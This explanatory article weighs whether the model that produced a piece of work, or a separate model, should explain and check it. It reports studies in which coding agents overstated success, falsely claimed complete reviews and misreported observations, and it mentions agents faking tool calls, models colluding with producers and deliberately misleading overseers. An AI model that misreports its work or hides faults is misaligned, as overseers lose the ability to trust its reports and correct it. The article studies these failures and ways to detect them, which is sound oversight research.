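# Who should explain an AI model's work: the model that produced it or a separate one?

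## What is being chosen when a model's work has to be explained?

AI models write computer code, mathematical proofs and research reports, and the people responsible for that work often cannot read all of it. Instead, they read a summary, an explanation, a list of objections or sometimes only a score. Increasingly, a model writes this account too, and somebody has to choose which one. The obvious candidate is the model that did the work, because it is already available and has access to all of the work. The alternative is a separate model, perhaps a weaker one or one trained differently.

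The explanations discussed here cover what a model made, what it did along the way, and whether the result is right. People easily confuse them with explanations of the internal computation that led to the output, which a neighbouring field tries to provide. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argued that a model's remarks about its own answer are not grounded in that computation, because a model asked to explain itself just runs again and predicts more text. But Sarkar also pointed out that users mostly want help understanding and judging the output. Someone who has had a model write a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does and whether to trust it, and a description of the neural network would only distract them.

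### A release that outran its readers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each containing a main result and any alternative proofs and consequences. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Reading takes much longer, as many of the papers run past 100 pages, and The Economist, quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), expects verification to take years.

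About 42% of the main results in the release had a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can test every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). (The Economist counted 127 papers with Lean code, though the two figures may measure different things.) For the rest, readers had only the text, and OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors. Within a day the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction on which two others depended, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, according to the newsletter thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI revised fourteen more, by the count in Techno-Science's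 *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

The papers were criticised for their writing as well as their errors. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) described a senior colleague who opened the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. Infobae reports, though, that Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he looked at did a better job of citing other people's work. But a proof can be correct and still teach its readers almost nothing. A month earlier, OpenAI had released a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was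 technically correct, but one of them said it was "not written for humans".

Besides the manuscripts and the Lean code, OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 families. People edited the write-up of one prominent result, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable. For an earlier batch of ten results, in August, OpenAI said that humans had prepared the manuscripts with the same model that found the proofs, as thezvi records in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

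### Who does what, and what the overseer gets

The *producer* is the model that did the work. The *explainer* is the model that writes the explanation or summary, and it may be the producer or another model. A *critic* is a model that points out flaws in the work without describing or defending it. The *overseer* is the person who must accept or reject the work, or a system acting for that person. For the manuscripts, the unreleased model was the producer, and any mathematician deciding whether to build on a result was an overseer.

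An invented case shows why it matters which kind of account the overseer asks for. A coding model writes a 600-line patch that makes a payment service retry any card charge that gets no reply within five seconds. The card processor may already have taken the money, with only the confirmation lost on its way back. The usual protection is to send the same reference number with both attempts, so that the processor can recognise the repeat and ignore it. This patch creates a new reference number for every attempt, so some customers will pay twice.

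A *summary* of the patch might read: "Adds automatic retries for card payments that time out, moves the timeout settings to a configuration file, and adds 14 tests, all passing." All of that is true, and an overseer who reads nothing else will probably approve the patch. The writer of a summary chooses what to mention. This helps the overseer decide where to look, but the overseer can't tell from the summary what the writer left out.

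An *explanation* has to describe how the code works: "If the processor does not reply within five seconds, the service builds a new request, with a new reference number, and sends it." The writer has to understand the code to write this sentence, but can write it without noticing the bug. An engineer who knows payment systems might spot the problem at "new reference number", but most other readers would miss it.

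A *critique* points directly to a fault, such as "Each retry creates a new reference number, so if the first charge succeeded and its reply was lost, the customer pays again." The fault is hard to find but easy to check, since the overseer only has to read one function. A *verdict* is even shorter, either "reject" or a number, such as an 85% chance of a serious bug. The overseer can act on it immediately and, over many patches, count how often such verdicts are right, but checking a single verdict means redoing the review.

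Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, built these distinctions into the training of a model. One task asked for the setting of a short story, and the answer given was a medieval kingdom. A second task asked whether that answer had a flaw, which it did. A third asked for a description of the flaw, and the critique said the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. A reader can check that critique against the story in seconds, unlike a bare "yes". Another task was to judge whether a critique was valid and helpful. This was necessary because the model had to critique even perfect answers, so the fact that it raised an objection was only weak evidence of a flaw.

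Verdicts also have a weakness, which is that a correct one can leave unclear which argument it applies to. This can happen even with Lean, which is about as strict as proof checkers get. A proof that passes in Lean is logically sound, though it may not be new or valuable. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in October a team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof with the written paper and found that the two did not correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a real solution, and OpenAI allows that its models may have found two different proofs. Lean's verdict was therefore probably right, but about a different argument from the one people were trying to read, and someone still had to establish what Lean had verified.

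### How far from the producer

Once the overseer knows what kind of account to ask for, there is the matter of who should write it. The arrangements on offer run roughly from nearest to the producer to furthest away:

1. **The same conversation.** The producer finishes the patch and the overseer asks it what it did. Its instructions, its abandoned attempts and its test results are all still in the text it is working from, as far as that text reaches back. So is the fact that the work is its own, which can make a model rate the work more kindly (self-attribution bias).
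2. **The same model in a fresh context.** The overseer opens a new conversation and pastes in the patch without the exchange that led to it. The model's abilities are unchanged, but the history has gone, except for whatever records the overseer chooses to include.
3. **The same weights in a separately trained role.** Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they make a model what it is. A developer can copy the producer's weights and train the copy further for one job, such as writing critiques. Saunders and colleagues did something close to this, except that they trained a single model on both answering and criticising. They wanted no gap in ability between the two, so that any mistake the model "knows about" as author would also be known to it as critic.
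4. **A different model from the same developer.** The two have separate weights. They may still share a good deal of training data and many of the same methods.
5. **A model from another developer.** This is usually the greatest distance an overseer can buy. It doesn't guarantee independence. Both models may have learned from much the same public text and may miss the same mistakes (shared blind spots), and distance alone does not rule out collusion, in which the second model hides or distorts its findings to help the producer.

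An explainer's capability is separate from its distance from the producer. A fresh copy of the producer is as capable as the producer, while a model from another company might be stronger, or too weak to follow the work. The mathematician in Information Age faced this problem when she asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, about the October manuscripts. It described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". The proof might be bad, but it might equally be that a less capable model could not follow an unfamiliar argument, or that it judged the claim too grand to be true. The overseer can't tell from the verdict alone, which is a good reason to want a critique that names the faulty step.

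The overseer also chooses what the second model sees. An overseer can give another company's model only the patch, or the patch with the complete log of commands and test runs. With the log, that model may be better able to explain what happened than a fresh copy of the model that wrote the patch would be without it.

### Three ways for an account to fail

Suppose the overseer of the payment patch gets the positive summary, which mentions retries and passing tests but leaves out the double charge. The omission could have three different causes.

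The producer may not have known that a lost reply can hide a successful charge. If so, its explanation will contain the same gap in understanding that caused the bug. This is *honest error*, and it can do a lot of damage. Sarkar retells the case of the New York lawyers who, in 2023, filed a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. It replied that they were and that legal databases held them, which it could have done without any plan to deceive.

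Or the writer may have a *habit of presenting work well*. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Saunders and colleagues warned that if raters don't check carefully, a model might learn to give solutions that look good to them but are systematically flawed. Such a model mentions the passing tests first and leaves out the awkward part or describes it vaguely. It can do this without having any goal specific to this patch or this overseer.

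The last possibility is *deliberate deception*, in which the model has detected that the patch can charge people twice and words the summary to hide this from the overseer. The model may have introduced the fault itself.

The summary could be identical in all three cases, so the overseer can't tell which one applies by reading it more closely. The remedies differ, though. A more capable explainer helps against honest error. An explainer with different training or no attachment to the work may do better against a habit of making the work look good, even if it is no more capable. Neither is enough against a producer that is trying to mislead, since it may also have prepared the work with the second reader in mind.

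The last case is why people who work on AI safety call some models *untrusted*. An untrusted model may be capable of deliberately misleading its overseer, and nobody has yet shown that it won't. The term doesn't imply that the model is deceptive. A small, old model that makes frequent mistakes may count as trusted because it couldn't sustain a deception if it tried. It is often hardest to establish trust in the most capable model, whose help the overseer would most like to have.

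### Putting numbers on a critic

Researchers who test critics and detectors report a few standard figures, including precision and recall. Suppose 10 out of 100 patches contain a serious bug, and a critic flags 12 patches, 6 of which are bad. Its *precision* is the share of its flags that are right, 6 out of 12, or 50%. Its *recall* is the share of the bad patches that it caught, 6 out of 10, or 60%. Either figure is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. For example, a critic that flags all 100 patches has 100% recall but only 10% precision.

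Many detectors give a score instead of a flag, and the overseer picks the cut-off. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures such a detector without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose two bad patches score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one bad and one good patch, the bad patch scores higher in all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

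A high AUROC can mislead when bad cases are rare. Suppose a detector with a fixed cut-off catches 90% of bad patches and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Among 1,000 patches with 100 bad ones, it raises 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so two alarms in three are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are bad, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so its precision drops to roughly 15% even though its AUROC is the same. Deliberate sabotage, if it happens at all, is presumably much rarer than ordinary bugs, so an overseer looking for it should expect most alarms to be false even from a good detector.

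## How accurate are the reports that models write about their own work?

Most overseers read an agent's *work report*, and few run a detector over its work. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and editing files. The work report is a message at the end of the task that describes what the agent did and achieved, and by default the agent writes it. The software around the agent also logs each command and its result, and the agent doesn't write that log. Several studies from 2026 compare the reports with the logs.

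### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took reports from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They drew 500 sessions at random and picked one report from each session that had one. After they removed messages that weren't clearly about work done, 435 reports remained. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and the log up to that point, and a second verified the labels. The researchers counted a claim as *unfaithful* if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records could support, but not merely because a test was absent.

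Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of those, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more, so most reports with an unfaithful claim had more than one.

To learn what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a second sample, which they collected in a different way. They started from problems that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had found in 20,574 sessions, and kept the cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims:

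| Kind of claim | Share | A case from the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reports "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reports that a to-do list grew from 6 items to 14, when it had added only four |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blames one audio component for a silent player without having isolated it |
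| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reports a new version as "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a check on the old one |

Some claims belong to two categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The 69.3% covers claims that users noticed and disputed. Users discover overstated success when they try the product and it fails, but they may never discover that a health check was credited to the wrong version. The random sample of 435 reports might therefore contain a different mix of categories.

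In one of the cases, an agent overstated its success without inventing any work. A user's program kept failing because its database lacked certain tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables at startup, and reported that they would now exist before the program tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user complained, the agent looked at the routine again and found that it split the database commands into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so the routine ran but created no tables. The agent had edited the code as it reported, but it had only inferred that the tables would exist because the program now called the routine.

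Fixing such a problem took a median of three further messages from the user and under six minutes of recorded agent time, although some cases took far longer (the mean was 12.71 minutes). That effort is tolerable when someone catches the error, but Yang and colleagues worry more about errors that nobody catches, because the next developer or agent to pick up the project will read the report and build on it.

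Inaccurate self-reports may be becoming relatively more important. Tang and colleagues found that they grew as a share of agents' failures over time, while failures overall became less frequent. Inaccurate reports themselves could have become either more or less frequent, since they were a growing share of a shrinking total.

### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

In real sessions, an annotator often has to judge whether the evidence supports a claim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a claim that a program can check. In its test, OverclaimBench, an agent is told to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief that includes how it scoped the review. The five tasks are a security audit, a review of cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release some payment software, a check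 of 240 mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next few weeks. Each collection is small enough for the proprietary models to take in at once, so none of those models had to skip files for lack of room.

The researchers recorded all the text that the agent's tools returned and counted a file as touched if this text included at least one line found only in that file. This standard is generous, since an agent gets credit for a 500-line file after seeing a single line. They also counted text read by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent gives part of the job. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the final report with the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it unmentioned or falsely claimed a complete review. The researchers repeated this judgement eight times per report, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases.

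They ran twelve models 20 times on each of five tasks, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Among these incomplete runs, 80.4% of the reports were misleading: 52.8% claimed a complete review and 27.5% did not mention the untouched files. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% (Claude Opus 5) to 96.2% (GPT-5.6-luna). The type of misleading report also varied by model. Opus 5 either admitted the gap or claimed to have read everything, whereas Grok-4.6 made the false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in 65.9% of them.

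In the most extreme example that Smyth and colleagues give, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. In a subtler example, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payment software. This was true, but a model can compile a file without reading it, and GPT-5.6-terra had never seen 85 of the files.

The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each collection, so they could see whether the unread files mattered:

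| What happened in the run | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Agent admitted a gap | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Agent left the gap unmentioned | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Agent falsely claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects 58.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The misses came mainly from unread lines, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to find it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. The false claim matters because it removes the overseer's reason to look again. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where defects were harder to spot, but their overseers knew that files remained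 unread.

A model can also misdescribe a file it has read. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a planted error and asked it to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form without mentioning the change, so it described a sound proof instead of the one in the file. The model hadn't written the proof, so using a separate explainer doesn't guarantee an accurate description.

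A follow-up experiment found that using subagents made models' work more thorough but didn't make their reports on unfinished work more candid. Six models did the same tasks, sometimes told to use subagents and sometimes told not to. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the number of incomplete runs fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. But among incomplete runs, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The share of all runs that ended in a misleading report still fell from about 46% to about 30%, because more agents finished the job. In the runs with subagents, the main agent was partly reporting on reading that subagents had done, and Anthropic acknowledges, in a document that Smyth and colleagues cite, that Opus 5 can pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them.

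### Pull requests, and what a short report leaves out

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, with a description that reviewers read before deciding whether to accept the change. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They found that 406 of them, or 1.7%, had descriptions that were highly inconsistent with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

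This is far below 37%, mainly because the two studies measured different things. Gong and colleagues used a formula that checks whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, whether the kinds of files it mentions were actually changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. The formula does not test whether the code works. The database report would probably have passed, since the agent had edited relevant files and described the edits. Even for the clear mismatches it was meant to catch, the formula had a recall of only 54.8% and a precision of 74.2% on 600 pull requests that two of the researchers labelled by hand.

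The researchers then sorted 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions by type. In 45.4% the agent claimed changes that the code didn't contain, in 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% the text was boilerplate or unfinished. These are percentages of the inconsistent descriptions, not of all pull requests.

Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest. They may have noticed the mismatch and lost confidence. Some of these requests may also have been abandoned drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check whether the change is empty and whether the description is still labeled "work in progress".

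A report can also be accurate in every sentence and still omit most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much reports omit, using the same collection of sessions as Yang and colleagues. They matched each claim in a report to an action in the log and found that, across 5,115 sessions, the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. They also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of actions the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. Compared with the logs, its lists had an average F1 score of 0.202. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.

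The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Reports need to be selective, because a full account would be as long as the log. But the model that did the work chooses the claims, and the overseer gets little indication of when it chose badly. Reports were almost equally incomplete whether or not the developer later had to change or remove the agent's code (the difference was about 1.6 percentage points).

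Many agents announce a plan before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when an agent kept to its plan, the steps implied by its report tended to follow the log. The further the work departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match). For example, an agent that planned to edit a file and run the tests, but never ran them, might still write a report implying that it had. The measure is rough because it sorts all actions into six types and most reports contain only a handful of claims. Still, it suggests that an overseer should be especially careful with a report that closely matches the original plan when the session visibly departed from it.

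### Why a false report does not prove a lie

Each of these studies compared a report with a record, and none measured what the agent was trying to do. A mismatch can come from an honest error, a habit of presenting work well, or deliberate deception. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that fail a task and report success. It defines these cases by whether the log supports completion and whether the report claims it, and does not treat a mismatch as evidence of intentional deception.

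The database case looks like an honest error, because the agent apparently misunderstood its own routine and repeated the misunderstanding in its report. Ignorance is a less likely explanation for the agent that opened one proof out of 240, since the text it was working from included a record of what it had opened. But that agent may simply have produced the sentence that usually ends a review, without checking it against anything.

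Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations. The people or programs that grade an agent's work during training may see only the final report, and so reward a confident claim of completion whether or not it is true. (Training can make wrong answers more convincing in other settings too.) Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always finished what they claimed to have finished, and so never learned the difference between completing a task and claiming to. The researchers tested neither explanation. They note that OpenAI has trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks, and that the later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

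The errors tend to make the work look better than it was. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. This pattern could reflect a habit of overstating success, but it is equally consistent with deception. Some mistakes did not favor the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, when one of them had scored 36 and 22. The same report also left out four tasks on which the delivered version had got worse. An overseer therefore has more reason to trust an agent's admission that something is unfinished than its claim that everything works.

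To show intent, researchers would need evidence that the model recognised the gap between its report and the log and chose its words to hide it, such as a change in its reports when it believed nobody would check them. These comparisons of reports with logs can't provide that evidence.

The samples are also limited. The developers in *SWE-chat* chose to record their sessions and worked on public projects, which excludes most company code, and sessions that a developer abandoned may have left no log. Yang and colleagues used the same collection as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, so their results aren't independent. Claude Code alone accounted for 82.9% of the sessions in the version that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. OverclaimBench has only five tasks, and its designers used large file collections with scattered evidence because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Its rates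 therefore describe demanding reviews and shouldn't be generalized to everyday requests.

Users' complaints can't replace such measurements, because people post about the failures they have noticed. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 accounts of agent failures from Reddit. In 10.3% of them, the agent had reported an action it never took. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures these users considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

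The evidence has a larger gap when it comes to choosing between the producer and a separate explainer, because none of these studies had a second model or a person write a report on the same sessions. The figures show that having a model report on its own work often fails, but without that comparison we can't conclude that a different author would have done better.

### Checking the report against the records

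An overseer doesn't have to trust the report, because another program can compare it with the log. Yang and colleagues built one such program, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the log up to the moment of the report, but not what the user later discovered. It picks out the claims it can check and works through questions based on the four categories of error: whether the log supports the reported observations, whether the report attributes evidence to the right thing, how much of the task the agent completed, and what supports any technical explanation. It gives a verdict on each claim, with the relevant excerpts and its reasons.

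The comparison was with a plain prompt. The same model received the same reports and logs, which it could read and search as it liked, and the question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" On 2,356 claims that the researchers had labelled, the results were:

| | Recall on unfaithful claims | Precision on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 86.98% | 90.93% |
| Plain prompt | 59.71% | 78.75% |

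These rates imply that about a fifth of the claims, some 480, were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught roughly 420 of them and raised about 40 false alarms, while the plain prompt caught about 290 and raised nearly 80. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the difference and the plain prompt missed it. FaithDetector could also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file because nobody had checked that the file was there, even though the installation had succeeded and normally creates that file.

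With the same error rates, FaithDetector's precision would drop to about 44% if only 2% of claims were unfaithful. The test may also overstate the detector's accuracy, since Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector.

A model with access to the log may still check a report badly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide whether the log supported claims that their simple matching rules couldn't classify. In a sample of 99 claims, hand coding found 36% supported, while the model found 67% supported. The model agreed so poorly with the hand coding that the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts. The claims were difficult, and the model may have been too weak to judge them. It also came from the same family as most of the agents that wrote the reports, so its verdicts may have been biased in their favour,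 though the study couldn't test for this.

Even a perfect comparison would miss a fault that the report never mentions. The positive summary of the payment patch contained no unfaithful claim, but customers would still have paid twice. The method also needs a log that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts that the agents had faked tool calls.

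FaithDetector's results are a good argument for keeping logs and giving the checker a detailed list of questions, but they are weak evidence for using a different model as the checker. GPT-6 Astra did the checking in both arms, with the same records, so the gain of 27 percentage points in recall came from the procedure. The agents that wrote the reports might have caught just as many errors if they had been given the same questions and told to review their own logs. Testing this would require a third arm, in which each agent runs the FaithDetector procedure on its own report.

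## What does the producing model know that an outside model does not, and can it be trained to tell?

The best argument for letting the producer write the account is that it has more information than any other model. Suppose the coding model first tried to send the same reference number with the retry while writing the payment patch, got an error from the payment library, and then switched to creating a new number each time. An engineer who learned of that failed attempt would know exactly where to look. The producer still has a record of it in its context, but a model that receives only the finished patch does not.

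High rates of unfaithful reports don't refute this argument, because a model can have information and leave it out. The overseer therefore needs to know how much of the producer's information is exclusive to it, and whether training can get the producer to report that information.

### What an overseer can pass on

The producing model may be more skilled at the task than an outside model. It may also have context the outside model lacks, along with reasoning it wrote but didn't show and the computation behind its answer. An overseer can make up for some of these advantages much more easily than others.

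An outside model may lack the *skill* to follow the work. The overseer can then choose a model that has the skill, or use a fresh copy of the producer if the producer is the most capable model available.

*Context* is easy to pass on, because the log is text and would include the failed attempt with the reference number. A long session may contain more text than an outside model can read at once, but the producer has the same problem with its own history.

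Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and users often see little or none of it. The developer can give this text to another model, but other overseers may be unable to get it.

The model's *computation* is harder to share. As a model processes a conversation, it produces large sets of numbers called activations, which can carry information that never reaches the answer. These might give the model privileged access, meaning information about its own work that an outside model can't get from the transcript. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states the hypothesis that, with suitable prompting, a model can draw on internal variables that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour.

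Activations depend on the model's weights and the text it processes, so a copy of the producer that rereads the whole conversation will compute practically the same activations and have whatever access to them the producer had. A model with different weights won't, no matter how much text it receives.

An outside model could still read the activations through tools that translate them into words. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether this helps. They collected odd behaviour from real conversations and looked for its causes by editing the prompt and sampling new answers. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 tries, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs a and b. They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change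 the behaviour. Opus scored an AUROC of 0.814 from the transcript alone, and between 0.808 and 0.812 with any of three activation-reading tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro got worse with two of the three tools, falling from 0.793 to 0.654 with one of them.

Descriptions of a model's activations can mislead a predictor. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. A predictor that read only the transcript noticed this. When it also had descriptions of the activations, which mentioned famous streamers, it decided that the default setting didn't matter. Better interpretability tools may help, but for now an overseer can't assume that such tools will supply what the transcript lacks.

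Privileged access would also help with only some of the overseer's questions. It could help show whether the model believed its own report, or whether a remark by the user swayed it. It can't reveal the double charge if the producer never recognised the risk. To find that fault, the overseer needs a model that understands payment systems, whether or not it shares the producer's weights.

### Do models predict themselves better than outsiders do?

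Researchers usually test for privileged access by training two models on the same data about one of them. If that model then answers new questions about itself better than the other model answers them, it may be drawing on something that wasn't in the data.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that the producing model had an advantage over other models on three tasks. Two concern the network's internals. The third is closer to explaining a piece of work. The researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether Qwen3-8B would change its answer without the hint, and to what. Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, after the same training.

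Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 8.9%. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer changed in about half. If the model had information about the influence of hints, simply asking did not elicit it.

Later tests don't always find the advantage. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models questions about their own behaviour, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. Even strong models made simple mistakes. In one arithmetic problem, a short misleading statement changed the answer from 623 to 622 in 9 of 10 tries for GPT-5.5 and in all 10 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both models predicted that it would make no difference. Training improved the average score in three families of open models. However, when Llama and Qwen predicted each other's behaviour, the stronger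 Qwen could beat Llama at predicting Llama. An advantage for models predicting themselves did appear on one task between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the explainer's general capability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining itself.

Karvonen and colleagues ran the test with the same two models as Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model on 23,944 examples about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. The researchers aren't sure why their result differs. Privileged access may be a fragile effect. Alternatively, their questions may have been so varied that both models were still learning the target's general habits and would need more data before any private information could help.

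*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found positive evidence with another kind of test, which measured how much an explanation helps a third model predict what the explained model will do. Models' explanations of themselves helped more than explanations from other families of models, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from the written reasoning, which the outside models didn't have. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any reasoning, showed the advantage too, so the extra context is less likely to account for all of it. A model could still have this advantage without inspecting its computation, since it might name the considerations that usually influence its answers and be right about this case as well. On a simpler question, *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites Song and colleagues, who found that models predict their own sampling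 temperature (the setting that controls how random their word choices are) no better than they predict another model's.

The producing model therefore seems to have a real advantage over outside models in some settings, but overseers shouldn't rely on it, because a gap of 25 percentage points disappeared when the same two models were tested on more varied questions. A strong outside model may also be enough. The models that Karvonen and colleagues trained to predict themselves came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 on new cases and didn't clearly beat it, although Opus had no special training. This is less reassuring when the producer is the strongest model, because no stronger outside model exists.

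These are also mostly tests of whether a model can predict the effect of changing a prompt. Anyone who can run the model can measure that effect by changing the prompt. An overseer usually wants an explanation in sentences, and training worked less well for producing those. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give open-ended explanations of their behaviour, the explanations helped weaker models make predictions but misled stronger ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong.

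### Rewarding the account separately from the work

Even a model with accurate information about its work may have learned not to report it. This can happen when training gives one score to the patch and the report together, because admitting to skipped tests then lowers the score.

One remedy is to train the model to confess to misbehaviour, as Joglekar and colleagues did with an assistant in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). Rewarding the confession separately from the answer means that an admission doesn't lower the model's reward. For example, a coding agent's patch gets whatever score it deserves, and its account of the work is scored only for accuracy, so an agent that skipped the tests scores highest by admitting it.

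Separate rewards deal with the motive for hiding a known fault, but they can't help when the model doesn't know it made a mistake. As *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) points out, a model can describe its actions sincerely and still be wrong. If the producer of the payment patch never realised that a charge could succeed even if the reply was lost, it has nothing to confess. The developer's grader can make the same mistake, and will then reward the model for reporting no faults in a patch that charges customers twice.

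A model trained to disclose its failures may also stop doing so after further training. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes failure disclosure as unstable under reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The study used a controlled reporting task and doesn't claim to show how common the problem is in deployed models. Still, a developer who trains a model to disclose failures should test it again after each round of further training.

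### A second role inside the producer

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* takes the separation further by adding a second role, the observer, to the same model. The assistant still does the work and talks to users, while the observer only answers questions about the assistant. In one example, the assistant claimed to have run some code when it hadn't. When the user asked about it, the assistant repeated the claim, but the observer reported that no code had run.

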